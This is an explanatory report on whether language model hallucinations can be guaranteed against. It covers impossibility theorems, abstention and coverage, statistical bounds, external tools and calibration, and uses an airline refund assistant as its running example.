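# Language model outputs without hallucination: what can be guaranteed, and what external tools add

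## What a hallucination is and what a guarantee can promise

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it produces an answer piece by piece. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement in that answer that reads just like the statements around it. Developers have tried to reduce hallucinations with better training, web search, and connections to other programs such as calculators and proof checkers. A more ambitious aim is to rule them out entirely for some class of questions or, failing that, to quantify how often they will still occur.

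The pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. The model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. In pretraining, developers set the numbers inside the model by having it predict the next token across an enormous body of text. They then adjust its behaviour with further training. OpenAI, in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), points out that pretraining text has no true-or-false labels, so the model gets only examples of fluent language. Large models rarely misspell because spelling follows patterns that recur everywhere, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, and an invented date fits the sentence as well as the right one.

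Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none replied "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues also note that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models. A business that pays out money based on a model's answer needs to know more than that rates have fallen.

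### Wrong about the source, wrong about the world

The word "hallucination" comes from psychiatry, where it means a vivid perception with nothing there to perceive. The name has stuck for language models, though it has never fitted them very well. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched fourteen databases, found 333 records that defined the term for language models, and concluded that no consistent definition exists. They also relay a complaint from psychiatry that a model has no senses to deceive and that the metaphor stigmatizes people with schizophrenia. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports a philosophical objection that a model is indifferent to truth and so cannot misperceive it.

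Most practical disagreements about what counts as a hallucination are about what the answer has to agree with. In translation and summarization, every output has a source text, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives the standard definition as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". Once people began asking chatbots questions with no document attached, the term came to include factual errors as well.

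An error often contradicts both the source text and the facts. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a summary that says the US Food and Drug Administration rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article reports that the agency approved it in 2019. But an output can also contradict its source and still be true. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, imagine a model that is given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. It replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summarization might call that reply a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while one who works on general question answering might not, because it is true.

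*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) also measures outputs against the training data. In its example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics and names Tokyo. The right answer was Paris. Bang and colleagues do not count this as a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data. They class it as a problem of "factuality", which has to be checked against an outside authority. They sensibly separate the two because the remedies differ. Teaching a model to decline when unsure stops it inventing things, but only new information can correct an outdated fact.

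That distinction is less helpful to anyone responsible for the answers. A wrong answer is no better for a customer because the training data contained the same mistake. For a guarantee, a hallucination is therefore better defined more broadly, as a definite statement by a model that is false or that lacks support in the source it should rest on. This definition also includes lucky guesses, which are true but unsupported.

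Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, call a formal definition for the real world "extremely difficult", because nobody has a complete formal account of what ordinary sentences mean. Liu and colleagues argue that any definition has to settle which body of facts counts as true, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes priority when two conflict. Under their definition, an output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is judged false. A claim judged "unknown" does not count, whereas under the broader definition an unsupported claim does. Evaluating free text also requires splitting it into separate claims, which hedges make harder because "X is likely true" is a different claim from "X is true".

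A yes-or-no label also doesn't show how harmful an error is. *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (Reiter, 2025) compares two mistakes in the summary of a medical consultation. A false report that the patient was vomiting could lead to the wrong treatment, while the same false report about the patient's wife probably would not.

### A refund assistant and four questions

Suppose an airline uses a language model on its website to handle refunds. Its cheapest ticket, the Saver fare, is fully refundable within 24 hours of booking. After that, the airline deducts a $75 fee from the refund, unless it caused a delay of more than three hours. Customers ask the assistant three kinds of question: what a fare's rules are, how much a particular refund will be, and why a particular flight was late.

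Judging whether an answer is right or wrong requires a ground truth, meaning the correct answers against which to compare the outputs. Xu and colleagues write it as a function *f* that takes a question *s* and returns its one correct answer, *f*(*s*). If *s* is "What is the sum of binary numbers 10 and 11?", then *f*(*s*) is 101. For the fare rule, the correct answer depends on the text in force on the day of booking, and the refund can be calculated from that text with simple arithmetic. For the late flight, a correct answer exists because something delayed the aircraft, but the airline's best record of the cause may be a delay code that a dispatcher entered in a hurry. There may also be several acceptable ways to describe the cause, so a set of correct answers may work better than a single one.

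Abstention is an explicit refusal to give a definite answer, such as "I can't tell from the records; an agent will contact you". Researchers differ on whether it counts as hallucination. Under the formal definition in Xu and colleagues, a model hallucinates with respect to a ground truth *f* if, at every stage of its training, there is some question *s* on which its output differs from *f*(*s*). Taken literally, this definition counts "I don't know" against the model, because it differs from *f*(*s*). Kalai and colleagues place abstentions among the valid responses. Xu and colleagues proved that no computable model can reproduce every computable ground truth, and they call hallucination inevitable. OpenAI replies that it is not, "because language models can abstain when uncertain". The two claims do not really contradict each other, because they use different definitions of hallucination.

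*Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) clearly defines the relevant terms for an idealized system that can output Yes, No or Abstain. Only a wrong Yes or a wrong No is a hallucination. The system is sound if all its definite answers are correct, and it covers a set of questions if it gives a definite answer to each of them. Coverage can mean that set or, more loosely, the share of questions that get a definite answer. A sound system that covers a set answers every question in it correctly.

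Here are three versions of the refund assistant on the same four questions.

| Question | Correct answer | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a Saver ticket get a full refund 20 hours after booking? | Yes | Yes | Yes | abstains |
| Does it get a full refund three days after booking, with no delay? | No | No | No | abstains |
| What is the refund on a $240 Saver ticket in that second case? | $165 | $165 | $165 | abstains |
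| Why did flight 218 leave four hours late? | Failed hydraulic pump | Bad weather | abstains | abstains |
| **Sound on these four?** | | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Coverage** | | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Version C never gives a customer a false answer, but Imamura points out that any system can avoid hallucination by abstaining on every input, so it matters how large a domain the system can answer correctly. A claim of "no hallucinations" is therefore uninformative without the system's coverage, the share of questions it answers. It also matters which questions those are. Version B answers three questions in four, but it gives no answer to a passenger asking about a delay. Version A's one mistake could cost that passenger $75, because the airline waives the fee when it is at fault but not when the weather is.

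The same thing happens with published figures. OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test made of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The error rate falls by almost two thirds, but the model with fewer errors also gives slightly fewer right answers. Among only the questions that each model answered, the share of wrong answers falls from about 76% to about 54%, a much smaller improvement. Much of the rest of the drop came from answering fewer questions. Answering less often can be worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues tested four frontier models of late 2025 on SimpleQA with a stated penalty for wrong answers. When a wrong answer lost three or nine points and a right answer gained one, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than a system that always abstained.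 This suggests that the models judged their confidence poorly at the time, but abstaining still doesn't help someone who needs an answer.

### Three promises behind the same words

A supplier who sells the assistant to the airline could print "no hallucinations" in the brochure and mean any of three quite different things.

The supplier might mean a structural guarantee, one that holds for every output because of how the system works. Suppose the model only fills in a form with the fare class, the price and the two dates, and an ordinary program applies the refund rule and prints the amount. Then no arithmetic error by the model can reach the customer, whatever the customer types. This guarantee assumes that the program has no bugs, the fare table is up to date, and the form matches what the customer asked. If the customer wanted to cancel only the return leg but the form describes the whole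 trip, the refund will be wrong even though the arithmetic is correct. Because the guarantee depends on these assumptions, a buyer should ask to see them written out.

A statistical guarantee is weaker but much more widely available. It limits how often errors occur, for example to at most 1% of answers, for questions drawn in the same way as those in the test. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with detection, which finds individual failures after they happen. It also defines the risk separately for each input, because questions that are ambiguous or lack context can remain high-risk even when the average error rate is low. An assistant with a 1% average error rate could answer every fare question correctly but get one in ten delay questions wrong, if delay questions make up a tenth of the traffic.

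Such guarantees need an assumption about chance. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) runs a model repeatedly on a single task, with a fixed input, prompt and test of correctness, and no memory of earlier attempts. It assumes that the runs are independent and that each has the same probability *p* of success, so the chance that *n* runs all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.8, five runs all fail about 3 times in 10,000.

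That seems fair when one model answers the same question repeatedly, but not when the questions differ. Suppose the model never fails on half of them, and each run fails 40% of the time on the other half. The average failure rate is still 20%, but five runs now all fail about 51 times in 10,000, sixteen times as often as if every question had a 20% failure rate. *Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk* (2026) criticizes earlier analyses for a related mistake. Samples from the same model tend to go wrong together, so when several models each produce several samples, the paper's analysis first draws a hidden error rate for each model and then draws that model's samples. Its bound tightens as the system requires more agreement before answering, but the system then abstains on more queries, so here too the risk figure means little without the coverage.

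The third possibility is that the supplier has only a measured error rate. Graders checked the assistant's answers to 300 questions and found no mistakes. If the graders were right, those 300 answers were free of mistakes. The result applies to next month's customers only if their questions resemble the test questions. Even then, the size of the test limits what it can show, because a system that errs on 1% of questions will answer 300 random ones without a mistake about one time in twenty. The questions can also change suddenly, for example when the airline introduces a new fare, and then neither the measured rate nor any statistical guarantee based on the old questions still applies.

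### The three open problems

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, computer scientists at the National University of Singapore, did not stop at their impossibility result. In Appendix H of the same paper they listed three problems that it left open:

- Which real-world problems can language models provably handle without hallucination? They divide this into what a model can compute in theory, how complex the real problems are, and how a model could reach its theoretical ability within some limited realm.
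- How can hallucination be detected and corrected with external knowledge sources and reasoning tools? Here they also ask whether models can find the right tool for a problem, and whether developers should train one model that does everything or one that uses tools well.
- How can one quantify the risk of hallucination for a real-world problem? They suggest that probabilistic methods could help to bound it, and they want the figure in order to identify where deployment is safe even if some hallucination is unavoidable.

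A single customer can raise all three at once by asking, "Flight 218 was four hours late, so I cancelled. Do I get the whole $240 back?" A program can easily do the arithmetic. The waiver is in the fare rules, but the assistant has to find the right version. Whether the waiver applies depends on why the aircraft was late, and the airline's only record of the reason may be the dispatcher's code.

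## Deciding whether a task can be done without error at all

Before an airline pays anyone to make its refund assistant reliable, it should find out whether any of the assistant's tasks is impossible to do without error. Xu and colleagues proved that hallucination is inevitable for every computable model, but their theorem still leaves a great deal that can be done without error. The easiest way to see how much is to go through the proof.

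### A ground truth built to contradict every model

The proof uses the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor devised in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models under consideration, list all possible questions, and write down each model's answer to each question. Here are the first three of each, with whole numbers as the answers:

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
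|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **4** | 3 | 6 |
| Model 1 | 5 | **2** | 6 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 3 | **5** |
| Ground truth | 5 | 3 | 6 |

The bottom row is built from the bold entries on the diagonal. The correct answer to question 0 is model 0's answer plus one, the correct answer to question 1 is model 1's answer plus one, and so on down the list. Each of these three models gets two questions right, but the model in row *i* is always wrong on question *i*, no matter how long the list is.

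The argument requires a computably enumerable set of models, which is a set that a program can list one model at a time. Each model must also be a total computable function, meaning that it finishes with an output on every input. The ground truth is then computable too, because a program can find the correct answer to question 500 by running model 500 on it and adding one to the output. More training does not avoid the problem, because Xu and colleagues give every stage of a model's training its own row in the table. The model after one example and the same model after a billion examples both appear there, and both fail.

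They prove three theorems in this way:

- Theorem 1: for any computably enumerable set of models, there is a computable ground truth on which every model in the set hallucinates, at every stage of training. All existing language models belong to one such set, because they run in polynomial time (the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length).
- Theorem 2: there is also a computable ground truth on which each of those models is wrong infinitely often. Here the correct answer to question *i* has to differ from the answers of models 0 to *i*, so model 2 is wrong on question 2 and on every question after it.
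- Theorem 3: for any single computable model, there is a computable ground truth that defeats it, again on infinitely many questions. This follows from the other two, applied to a set with just one model in it.

### From the formal world to a real task

All three theorems start with the models and then construct a ground truth that those models get wrong. Even if every model fails at some task, there may be no single task at which every model fails, just as everyone has a birthday but not the same one.

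The second claim is false for computable tasks. If a program computes the ground truth, it gets every answer right, and it counts as a model under the definition in Xu and colleagues, which admits any total computable function from text to text. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove a version with the order of the quantifiers reversed, in which a single ground truth makes every computable model err infinitely often. That ground truth can't be computable, because a program that computed it would be a model that never errs.

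A short program can compute the refund on a Saver ticket. Theorem 3 supplies a ground truth on which this program fails, such as "pay one dollar more than this program pays", but that is not the airline's refund rule. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes from a version of Theorem 1 that "hallucination-free LLMs are mathematically impossible". This does not follow, because the theorem rules out a model that is correct against every possible ground truth, while the airline only needs one that is correct against its own fare rules.

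Xu and colleagues make a similar leap. They argue that their formal world is part of the real world, so real models must hallucinate too. In an e-mail quoted in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*, they write that for any model there is "a part of the real world that it cannot learn". But their proof only constructs a function from the model's own outputs, and it doesn't show that anyone will ever need that function. Their argument is stronger for a system that has to answer every question. A user could ask such a system whether any given computer program will eventually stop, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no computable procedure always gets this right. So their more careful statement, that models trained only on pairs of questions and answers will hallucinate "when used as general problem solvers", seems right to the extent that the model must always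 answer. That statement doesn't cover a refund assistant, which only has to handle one kind of problem.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Scientific American that the proof appears accurate but is too broad to explain why particular errors happen. He added that models also hallucinate on simple requests, which a theorem about impossible tasks cannot explain.

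The infinitely many errors in Theorem 2 are also compatible with a negligible error rate. For example, there are infinitely many questions longer than a billion characters, but no customer will ever type one. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough good training data, a suitable training method and some knowledge of how long inputs tend to be, developers can make the probability of hallucination as low as they like, even though the model still fails on infinitely many inputs. This is hardly practical, because the proof assumes nothing about the ground truth. The model therefore can't count on any pattern to generalize from one question to another, and there are about 10¹⁴³ strings of 100 characters made from 26 letters and a space.

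### What a model can learn perfectly

Xu and colleagues also have a positive result, Theorem E3. For any computably enumerable set of total computable functions, some model can learn every function in the set without error, each from a finite number of examples.

The classic way to build such a learner is to have it work down a list of candidate functions and answer with the first one that fits all the examples so far. Suppose the candidates are refund rules with a cancellation fee of $0, $1, $2 and so on without limit. A single example, a $165 refund on a $240 ticket, eliminates every fee below $75. From then on the model computes every refund correctly, even for ticket prices it has never seen. A companion result, Theorem E2, shows that all the functions a given model can learn perfectly must lie within some computably enumerable set.

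The theorem guarantees only that some hallucination-free model exists, and a commercially available model may not be one. There may also be no way to tell when the learning is finished. Xu and colleagues give the example of functions that equal zero on all but finitely many inputs. A model can learn any of them by memorizing the exceptions it has seen and answering zero to everything else. It will eventually be right on every input, but an observer can't know whether another exception is still to come. Their definition counts this model as free of hallucination because it requires only that some stage of training be free of errors. The airline's customers use whichever stage the airline deployed, which may still make errors. Someone who already knows the rule should therefore program it rather than hope that a model has learned it.

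### What a tool changes

A model connected to a calculator is still one computable function from questions to answers, because the calculator always computes the same functions. That function has its own row in the table, so the diagonal construction ensures that it answers at least one question wrongly, like every other function there. The same is true of a code interpreter with a time limit, a fixed copy of an encyclopedia, or a committee of models.

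The diagonal construction does not work when a tool has information about the ground truth itself. The construction starts from the system's fixed answers, and the correct answers are then chosen to contradict them. If the tool looks up the correct answer, any change to that answer also changes the system's output, so there is no fixed row to contradict.

Xu and colleagues group search engines, code interpreters and calculators under knowledge-enhanced models. They argue that Theorem 3 doesn't apply to any of these because the model receives information about the ground truth from a source other than training examples. This argument holds for a database of correct answers but not for a calculator, which would give the same outputs whatever the ground truth was. They also say that whether the approach scales to real tasks is an open problem.

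Shi, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, turn the idea into a theorem. They add an oracle, an external source that the model can consult on any question, and define the correct answer as whatever the oracle replies. A model that copies the reply therefore never hallucinates, while any model without the oracle hallucinates on at least one question. They present this as a formal theory of retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents and adds them to the model's input. But the proof works only because the oracle is correct by definition, and a real search can return outdated information, such as last year's fare rules.

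The theorem is still useful as a standard for judging sources. The airline's fare table comes close to being an oracle, because the published rules determine whether a refund is correct. The dispatcher's delay code is much further from one, because it records what was wrong with the aircraft and the dispatcher can enter it incorrectly.

### How much a system can answer if it may abstain

A system can always stay sound by abstaining, so the remaining issue is how many questions it can answer while staying sound. Imamura gives a limit on this, and arithmetic is the clearest example.

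A standard set of axioms for whole-number arithmetic, with addition and multiplication, proves some sentences, such as "there is no largest prime number", and refutes others, such as "7 is even", by proving their negation. Kurt Gödel showed that if the axioms do not contradict one another, they also leave some sentences undecided. Someone might want a system that answers Yes to every provable sentence and No to every refutable one, and that may give any answer or abstain on the undecided ones. This seems a modest request, because every sentence the system must answer correctly has a proof one way or the other.

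No computable system that always produces an output can answer Yes to every provable sentence and to no refutable one. Logicians call these two sets of sentences computably inseparable, meaning that no program can sort all sentences into two groups with every provable one in the first and every refutable one in the second. Imamura points out that such a system would do this sorting, because the first group would be the sentences to which it answers Yes.

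The reason is another diagonal argument. For any such system *F*, a logician can write an arithmetical sentence that amounts to "*F* does not answer Yes to this sentence". If *F* answers Yes, the sentence is false and can be refuted from the axioms by going through *F*'s computation step by step, so *F* has answered Yes to a refutable sentence. If *F* answers No or abstains, the sentence is true and can be proved from the axioms in the same way, so *F* has failed to answer Yes to a provable sentence.

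A system can answer every settled sentence correctly if it doesn't always have to produce an output. A program can search through all proofs in order of length and answer when it finds a proof or a refutation, but it will run forever on an undecided sentence. A real product needs a time limit, after which it abstains, so it will miss some sentences that have very long proofs. Better engineering can reduce the number it misses, but by Imamura's theorem, no rule for when to give up can eliminate these misses.

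### Six kinds of task

For any single yes-or-no question, some program gives the right answer, because one program always prints Yes, another always prints No, and one of them is right. A task can therefore be impossible for every program only if the same program has to answer a whole family of questions. A family is decidable if some program always stops and answers every question in it correctly.

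| Kind of task | Example | What a system that never errs can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Finite lookup | Which of our fares include a free bag? | Everything in the table |
| Efficiently computable | What is the refund on this ticket? | Everything, quickly |
| Hard to solve, easy to check | Can these crews cover all of next month's flights? | Yes, once it finds a roster that works; No, after a search that may take far too long |
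| Decidable at huge cost | Is this statement about adding whole numbers true? | Everything in principle, and many short cases in practice |
| Provable when true, but undecidable | Does this conclusion follow from these premises by logic alone? | Yes, if it finds a proof in time, but it will miss some cases |
| Not determined by any available information | Why was the flight late, if nobody recorded the cause? | Nothing definite about the cause |

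Satisfiability is the standard example of a problem that is hard to solve but easy to check. The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a formula makes the whole formula true. For example, "(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C)" is true when A and C are true and B is false, which takes a few seconds to confirm. Finding such an assignment is much harder with hundreds of variables, because each extra variable doubles the number of combinations. An assignment that works is a certificate for a Yes, so a system that answers Yes only after checking one can't be wrong when it does. No comparably short certificate is known to work in general for a No.

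Xu and colleagues list problems on which they consider hallucination guaranteed for every model that runs in polynomial time. The list includes satisfiability and subset sum, which asks whether some of a given set of numbers add up to a target. Both entries depend on their stated assumption that P ≠ NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Almost all experts believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. If they were equal, some polynomial-time program would solve both problems without error.

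Beliefs of this kind can be wrong. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Bill Gasarch published notes from two years earlier on why he believed P ≠ NP. One reason was that many people had looked for a fast algorithm and failed. He had given the same reason for believing that no algorithm for 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, could do much better than *n*² steps. That belief was shown to be false in October 2026. He had a stronger reason for believing P ≠ NP, which was that a fast algorithm for satisfiability would give one for every problem in NP.

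Later that month, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that satisfiability with three variables per clause needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for *n* variables and some constant *c* above zero. Satisfiability is still a hard problem, though. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm takes about 2 to the power of *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*) steps, up to a constant in the exponent. That exponent grows only slightly more slowly than *n*, whereas for a polynomial-time algorithm it would have to grow no faster than log *n*. The result also doesn't improve on the best algorithms for subset sum, which still need roughly 2^(*n*/2) steps. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to trying every combination on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses,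 which includes every input that could fit in a computer's memory. P versus NP remains open, and Fortnow had already noted in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that the hundreds of results OpenAI released in early October brought it no closer to a resolution.

Other entries in the list need no such assumption. Presburger arithmetic consists of statements about whole numbers that use addition but not multiplication, such as "every number is either twice some number or one more than that". It is decidable, and Imamura cites it as a case where the limit on abstaining systems disappears. But any program that decides it needs at least 2^(2^(*cn*)) steps on some statements of length *n*, where *c* is a positive constant. When *cn* is 10, that is a number with 309 digits. Logical consequence in first-order logic, the usual language for statements with "every" and "some", is undecidable.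 "Someone is loved by everyone, so everyone loves someone" is a valid inference, and a program that searches through proofs will eventually confirm it. If an inference is invalid, the same search may never end, and no program can always tell whether an inference is valid.

These hardness results are about the worst case, so they guarantee that a system will fail on some inputs, not that it will fail on a typical one. They also assume that the system must answer. A program for Presburger arithmetic with a ten-second limit can decide many everyday statements and abstain on the rest without ever being wrong, so hardness limits the coverage of such a system but not its soundness.

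### Simple tasks that models still get wrong

Xu and colleagues tested their claims between December 2023 and May 2024 on five models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4 Turbo. In one test, they asked each model to list every string of a given length made from the letters a and b, and counted it as a pass if any of three attempts was complete. Llama 2 succeeded only up to length 2, and both versions of GPT-4 succeeded up to length 6. All five models failed at length 7, where the full answer is 128 strings.

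That test does not really demonstrate a computational limit. The 128 strings of length 7 total only 896 characters, and the models had room for several times as much. Listing all strings of length *n* does take exponential time, because the answer has 2ⁿ entries, so any system will run out of time or space at some length. But a system can honestly decline when the answer is too long. If asked for all the strings of length 40, it can correctly reply that the list would have about a trillion lines.

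Xu and colleagues also tested models on a task they class as learnable. After seeing five examples, each model had to return the first, second or fifth character of a string. All five models could return the first character, even from strings of 1,024 characters, but none could reliably return the fifth from strings of 256 characters or more. Xu and colleagues suggest that the training data had too few examples of counting and indexing, or that the models had not reached their theoretical limits.

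These tests are now history, and the closest recent measurements come from Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*. Sato measures a "zero-error horizon", the largest size up to which a model gets every single case right. GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025 that newer ones have since replaced, had these horizons without tools:

| Task | Every case correct up to | First failure found |
|---|---|---|
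| Multiply two numbers | 126 | 127 × 82 = 10,314 (should be 10,414) |
| Is the number of 1s even or odd? | 4 digits | 11000: "odd" (should be even) |
| Are the brackets balanced? | 10 brackets | One closing bracket too many: "balanced" |
| Fewest colours for a network | 4 points | "3" (should be 2) |

In the multiplication test, the model had to reply with only the number, so it could not write out its working. But Sato found that the version of GPT-5.2 that reasons before answering also often got the brackets wrong.

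These results suggest that testing every case can guarantee correct answers on a small finite task without any tools. Up to 126 there are 15,876 ordered pairs to multiply, and GPT-5.2 got all of them right. High average accuracy doesn't provide the same guarantee. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, was right on 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99, but its horizon was only 42. The guarantee also holds only for the exact prompt tested, with the model set to always choose its most likely token. When Sato reworded the multiplication prompt, the horizon of a smaller Qwen model varied between 26 and 43.

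All of these tasks are trivial with code. One short line of Python lists the 128 strings, and another picks out the fifth character. (Xu and colleagues had told the models not to reply with a script.) Sato notes that a model with a calculator may have an infinite horizon for multiplication. But such a model can still make mistakes if it does a small sum without calling the calculator, or if it misuses the result. A developer can remove the first risk by having ordinary software send every calculation to the tool.

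### Does the cost of one token set a limit?

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) give a different argument that failure is inevitable. A language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for an input of a given length, however hard the question is. For *N* tokens, each represented by a list of *d* numbers, they estimate this at roughly *N*² × *d* operations. They measured a small Llama model and found that it performed about 109 billion operations on any 17-token input, whether it was a question about renewable energy or an algebra problem. They argue that a model can't carry out a task that needs more computation than the model does on the prompt containing it. They conclude that a model "will unavoidably hallucinate" on any task of size *n*, where *n* is smaller than *N*, if the computation the task needs grows like *n*³ or faster.

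The conclusion doesn't follow from the premise, though the premise is sound and does limit what a model can work out before it writes its first token. Since *N* is larger than *n*, *N*² × *d* is larger than *n*³ whenever *n* is no larger than *d*, and in large models *d* runs to thousands. The model therefore has enough computation available for quite large tasks, even if it uses it badly. A lack of computation doesn't explain GPT-5.2's mistake on 11000 either, since counting the 1s in five digits takes only five steps.

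Their proof relies on the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that *some* problems need more than a given amount of time. The theorem doesn't show that matrix multiplication, one of their main examples, is one of those problems. The *n*³ they quote is the running time of the schoolbook method, and one of the October 2026 results that Computational Complexity lists lowers the exponent to about 2.25.

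The larger problem is that models write more than one token. A reply of a thousand tokens gets roughly a thousand times the computation, and each token can record an intermediate result for later ones to use, like the rows of a long multiplication on paper. Sikka and Sikka doubt that this helps, partly because each step still uses the same amount of computation. But each instruction in a computer chip also does a fixed amount of work, and chips carry out enormous computations by running many instructions. Sikka and Sikka also say that the allowance of reasoning tokens is far too small for many complex tasks. This stronger objection is decisive for exponential tasks, but a larger allowance can answer it for others. The model can also write a short program and have a computer run it, and then the amount of computation per token hardly matters. Sikka and Sikka themselves mention combined systems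 as a promising remedy.

They also argue that one model can't check another's work, because checking is often harder than solving. Their example is the claim that a certain route is the shortest way to visit 20 cities, which they say would mean comparing about 10¹⁷ routes if the checker used no shortcuts. But there are much faster methods, and the best ones that Computational Complexity mentions take roughly 2ⁿ time, which for 20 cities is about a million steps multiplied by some smaller factors. Some claims are also easier to check than others. Checking that a route is under 1,000 miles takes only 20 additions, while checking that no shorter route exists means ruling out every other route. A system that has to give a guarantee should make claims of the first kind where it can.

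### Where the refund questions fall

The airline sells a limited number of fares, each with a written set of conditions, so software can retrieve the right entry from a finite table without any chance of inventing one. Software can also efficiently compute a refund from the ticket price, the dates and the cause of any delay. Both tasks can be done without error on every question, provided that the table is current and the system has correctly identified which ticket and which rule the customer means.

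The question of what caused a delay can fall at either end of the classification, depending on the records available to the assistant. If a mechanic's report on flight 218 records the failed hydraulic pump, and the assistant can read it, the question is a lookup. If the only record is a code that could mean several things, no amount of computation will recover the cause, and a more powerful model will only produce a more fluent guess. The airline has to keep better records to move the question into an easier class.

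Even then, the assistant can give a definite answer to the passenger who cancelled a $240 ticket after the four-hour delay: "If we caused the delay, your refund is $240; if we didn't, it is $165." This is correct whatever caused the delay, and the passenger learns which fact to ask a human agent about.

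## Deciding what to leave to the model's memory

The airline can use a table and a short program for its fare rules and refund amounts. But customers will also ask about facts the language model retains from pretraining, such as which city an airport code stands for or when a partner airline began flying. Some of its answers from memory are almost certain to be right, and others are guesses. Kalai and colleagues prove a theorem that helps to tell the two apart, though people often quote its conclusion without its conditions.

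### Producing true statements and recognizing them

The theorem links a model's ability to produce true statements to its ability to recognize them. It uses these symbols:

- X is the set of plausible texts that the model might produce, which is finite for simplicity. It consists of the valid texts V and the errors E. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each.
- p is the probability distribution of the pretraining text. By assumption this text contains no errors, so the model learns only from valid statements.
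- p̂ is the distribution of the model's own output, and err is the probability that an output belongs to E.

Now imagine a test in which an examiner picks one text at a time and has to decide whether it is valid. Half of the texts come from p and are therefore valid. The other half are errors, picked from E with equal probability. The examiner looks up the probability p̂(x) that the model gives to each text x, and accepts the text if that probability is above 1/|E|. The share of texts that the examiner gets wrong is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". The theorem is:

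err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. Let T be the set of texts to which the model assigns a probability above 1/|E|. Then δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, the gap between how often the model's output falls in T and how often real text does.

The proof treats the examiner's two kinds of mistake separately. The first is accepting an error. Each error appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model produces each accepted error with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as often. The second is rejecting a valid text because its model probability is too low. Only half of the test is real text, so real text falls below the threshold twice as often as this mistake occurs in the test. The model's output falls below the threshold equally often, give or take δ. Valid texts below the threshold make up at most |V|/|E| of all the model's output, since there are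 at most |V| of them, each with probability at most 1/|E|. The rest of the output below the threshold must be errors. Adding the two cases gives the inequality.

Suppose a model has to complete the sentence "Mia's birthday is" but has never seen the date. It gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364. The examiner therefore rejects all of them, including the right one, which makes err_iiv one half. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 363/364, and the true rate is 364/365.

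If the model always replies "I don't know" instead, it makes no errors. That reply makes up all of the model's output and none of the real text about Mia, so δ is now 1 and the theorem allows this.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model's output fell in T more often than real text does, scaling down all the probabilities in T would improve its predictions, and a flexible enough model would learn to do this. OpenAI reprints measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward preferred answers.

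### Facts that appear only once

The theorem implies a high error rate where valid and invalid texts are hard to tell apart. Birthdays are an example, because a model can recognize the right one only if it was in the training data.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts are missing with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. They calculate the share of training examples whose question appears only once in the data, which they call the singleton rate, sr. If one of these examples were removed, the remaining data would no longer cover its question, so the singleton rate is a good estimate of the chance that the next question will be new. The correct answer to a new question might as well have been drawn at random after training ended, so no training method can enable a model to recognize it better than chance.

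The basic idea comes from Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, who showed that a calibrated model hallucinates at about the rate of missing facts. The newer version adds questions and abstention. For *N* training examples, it holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

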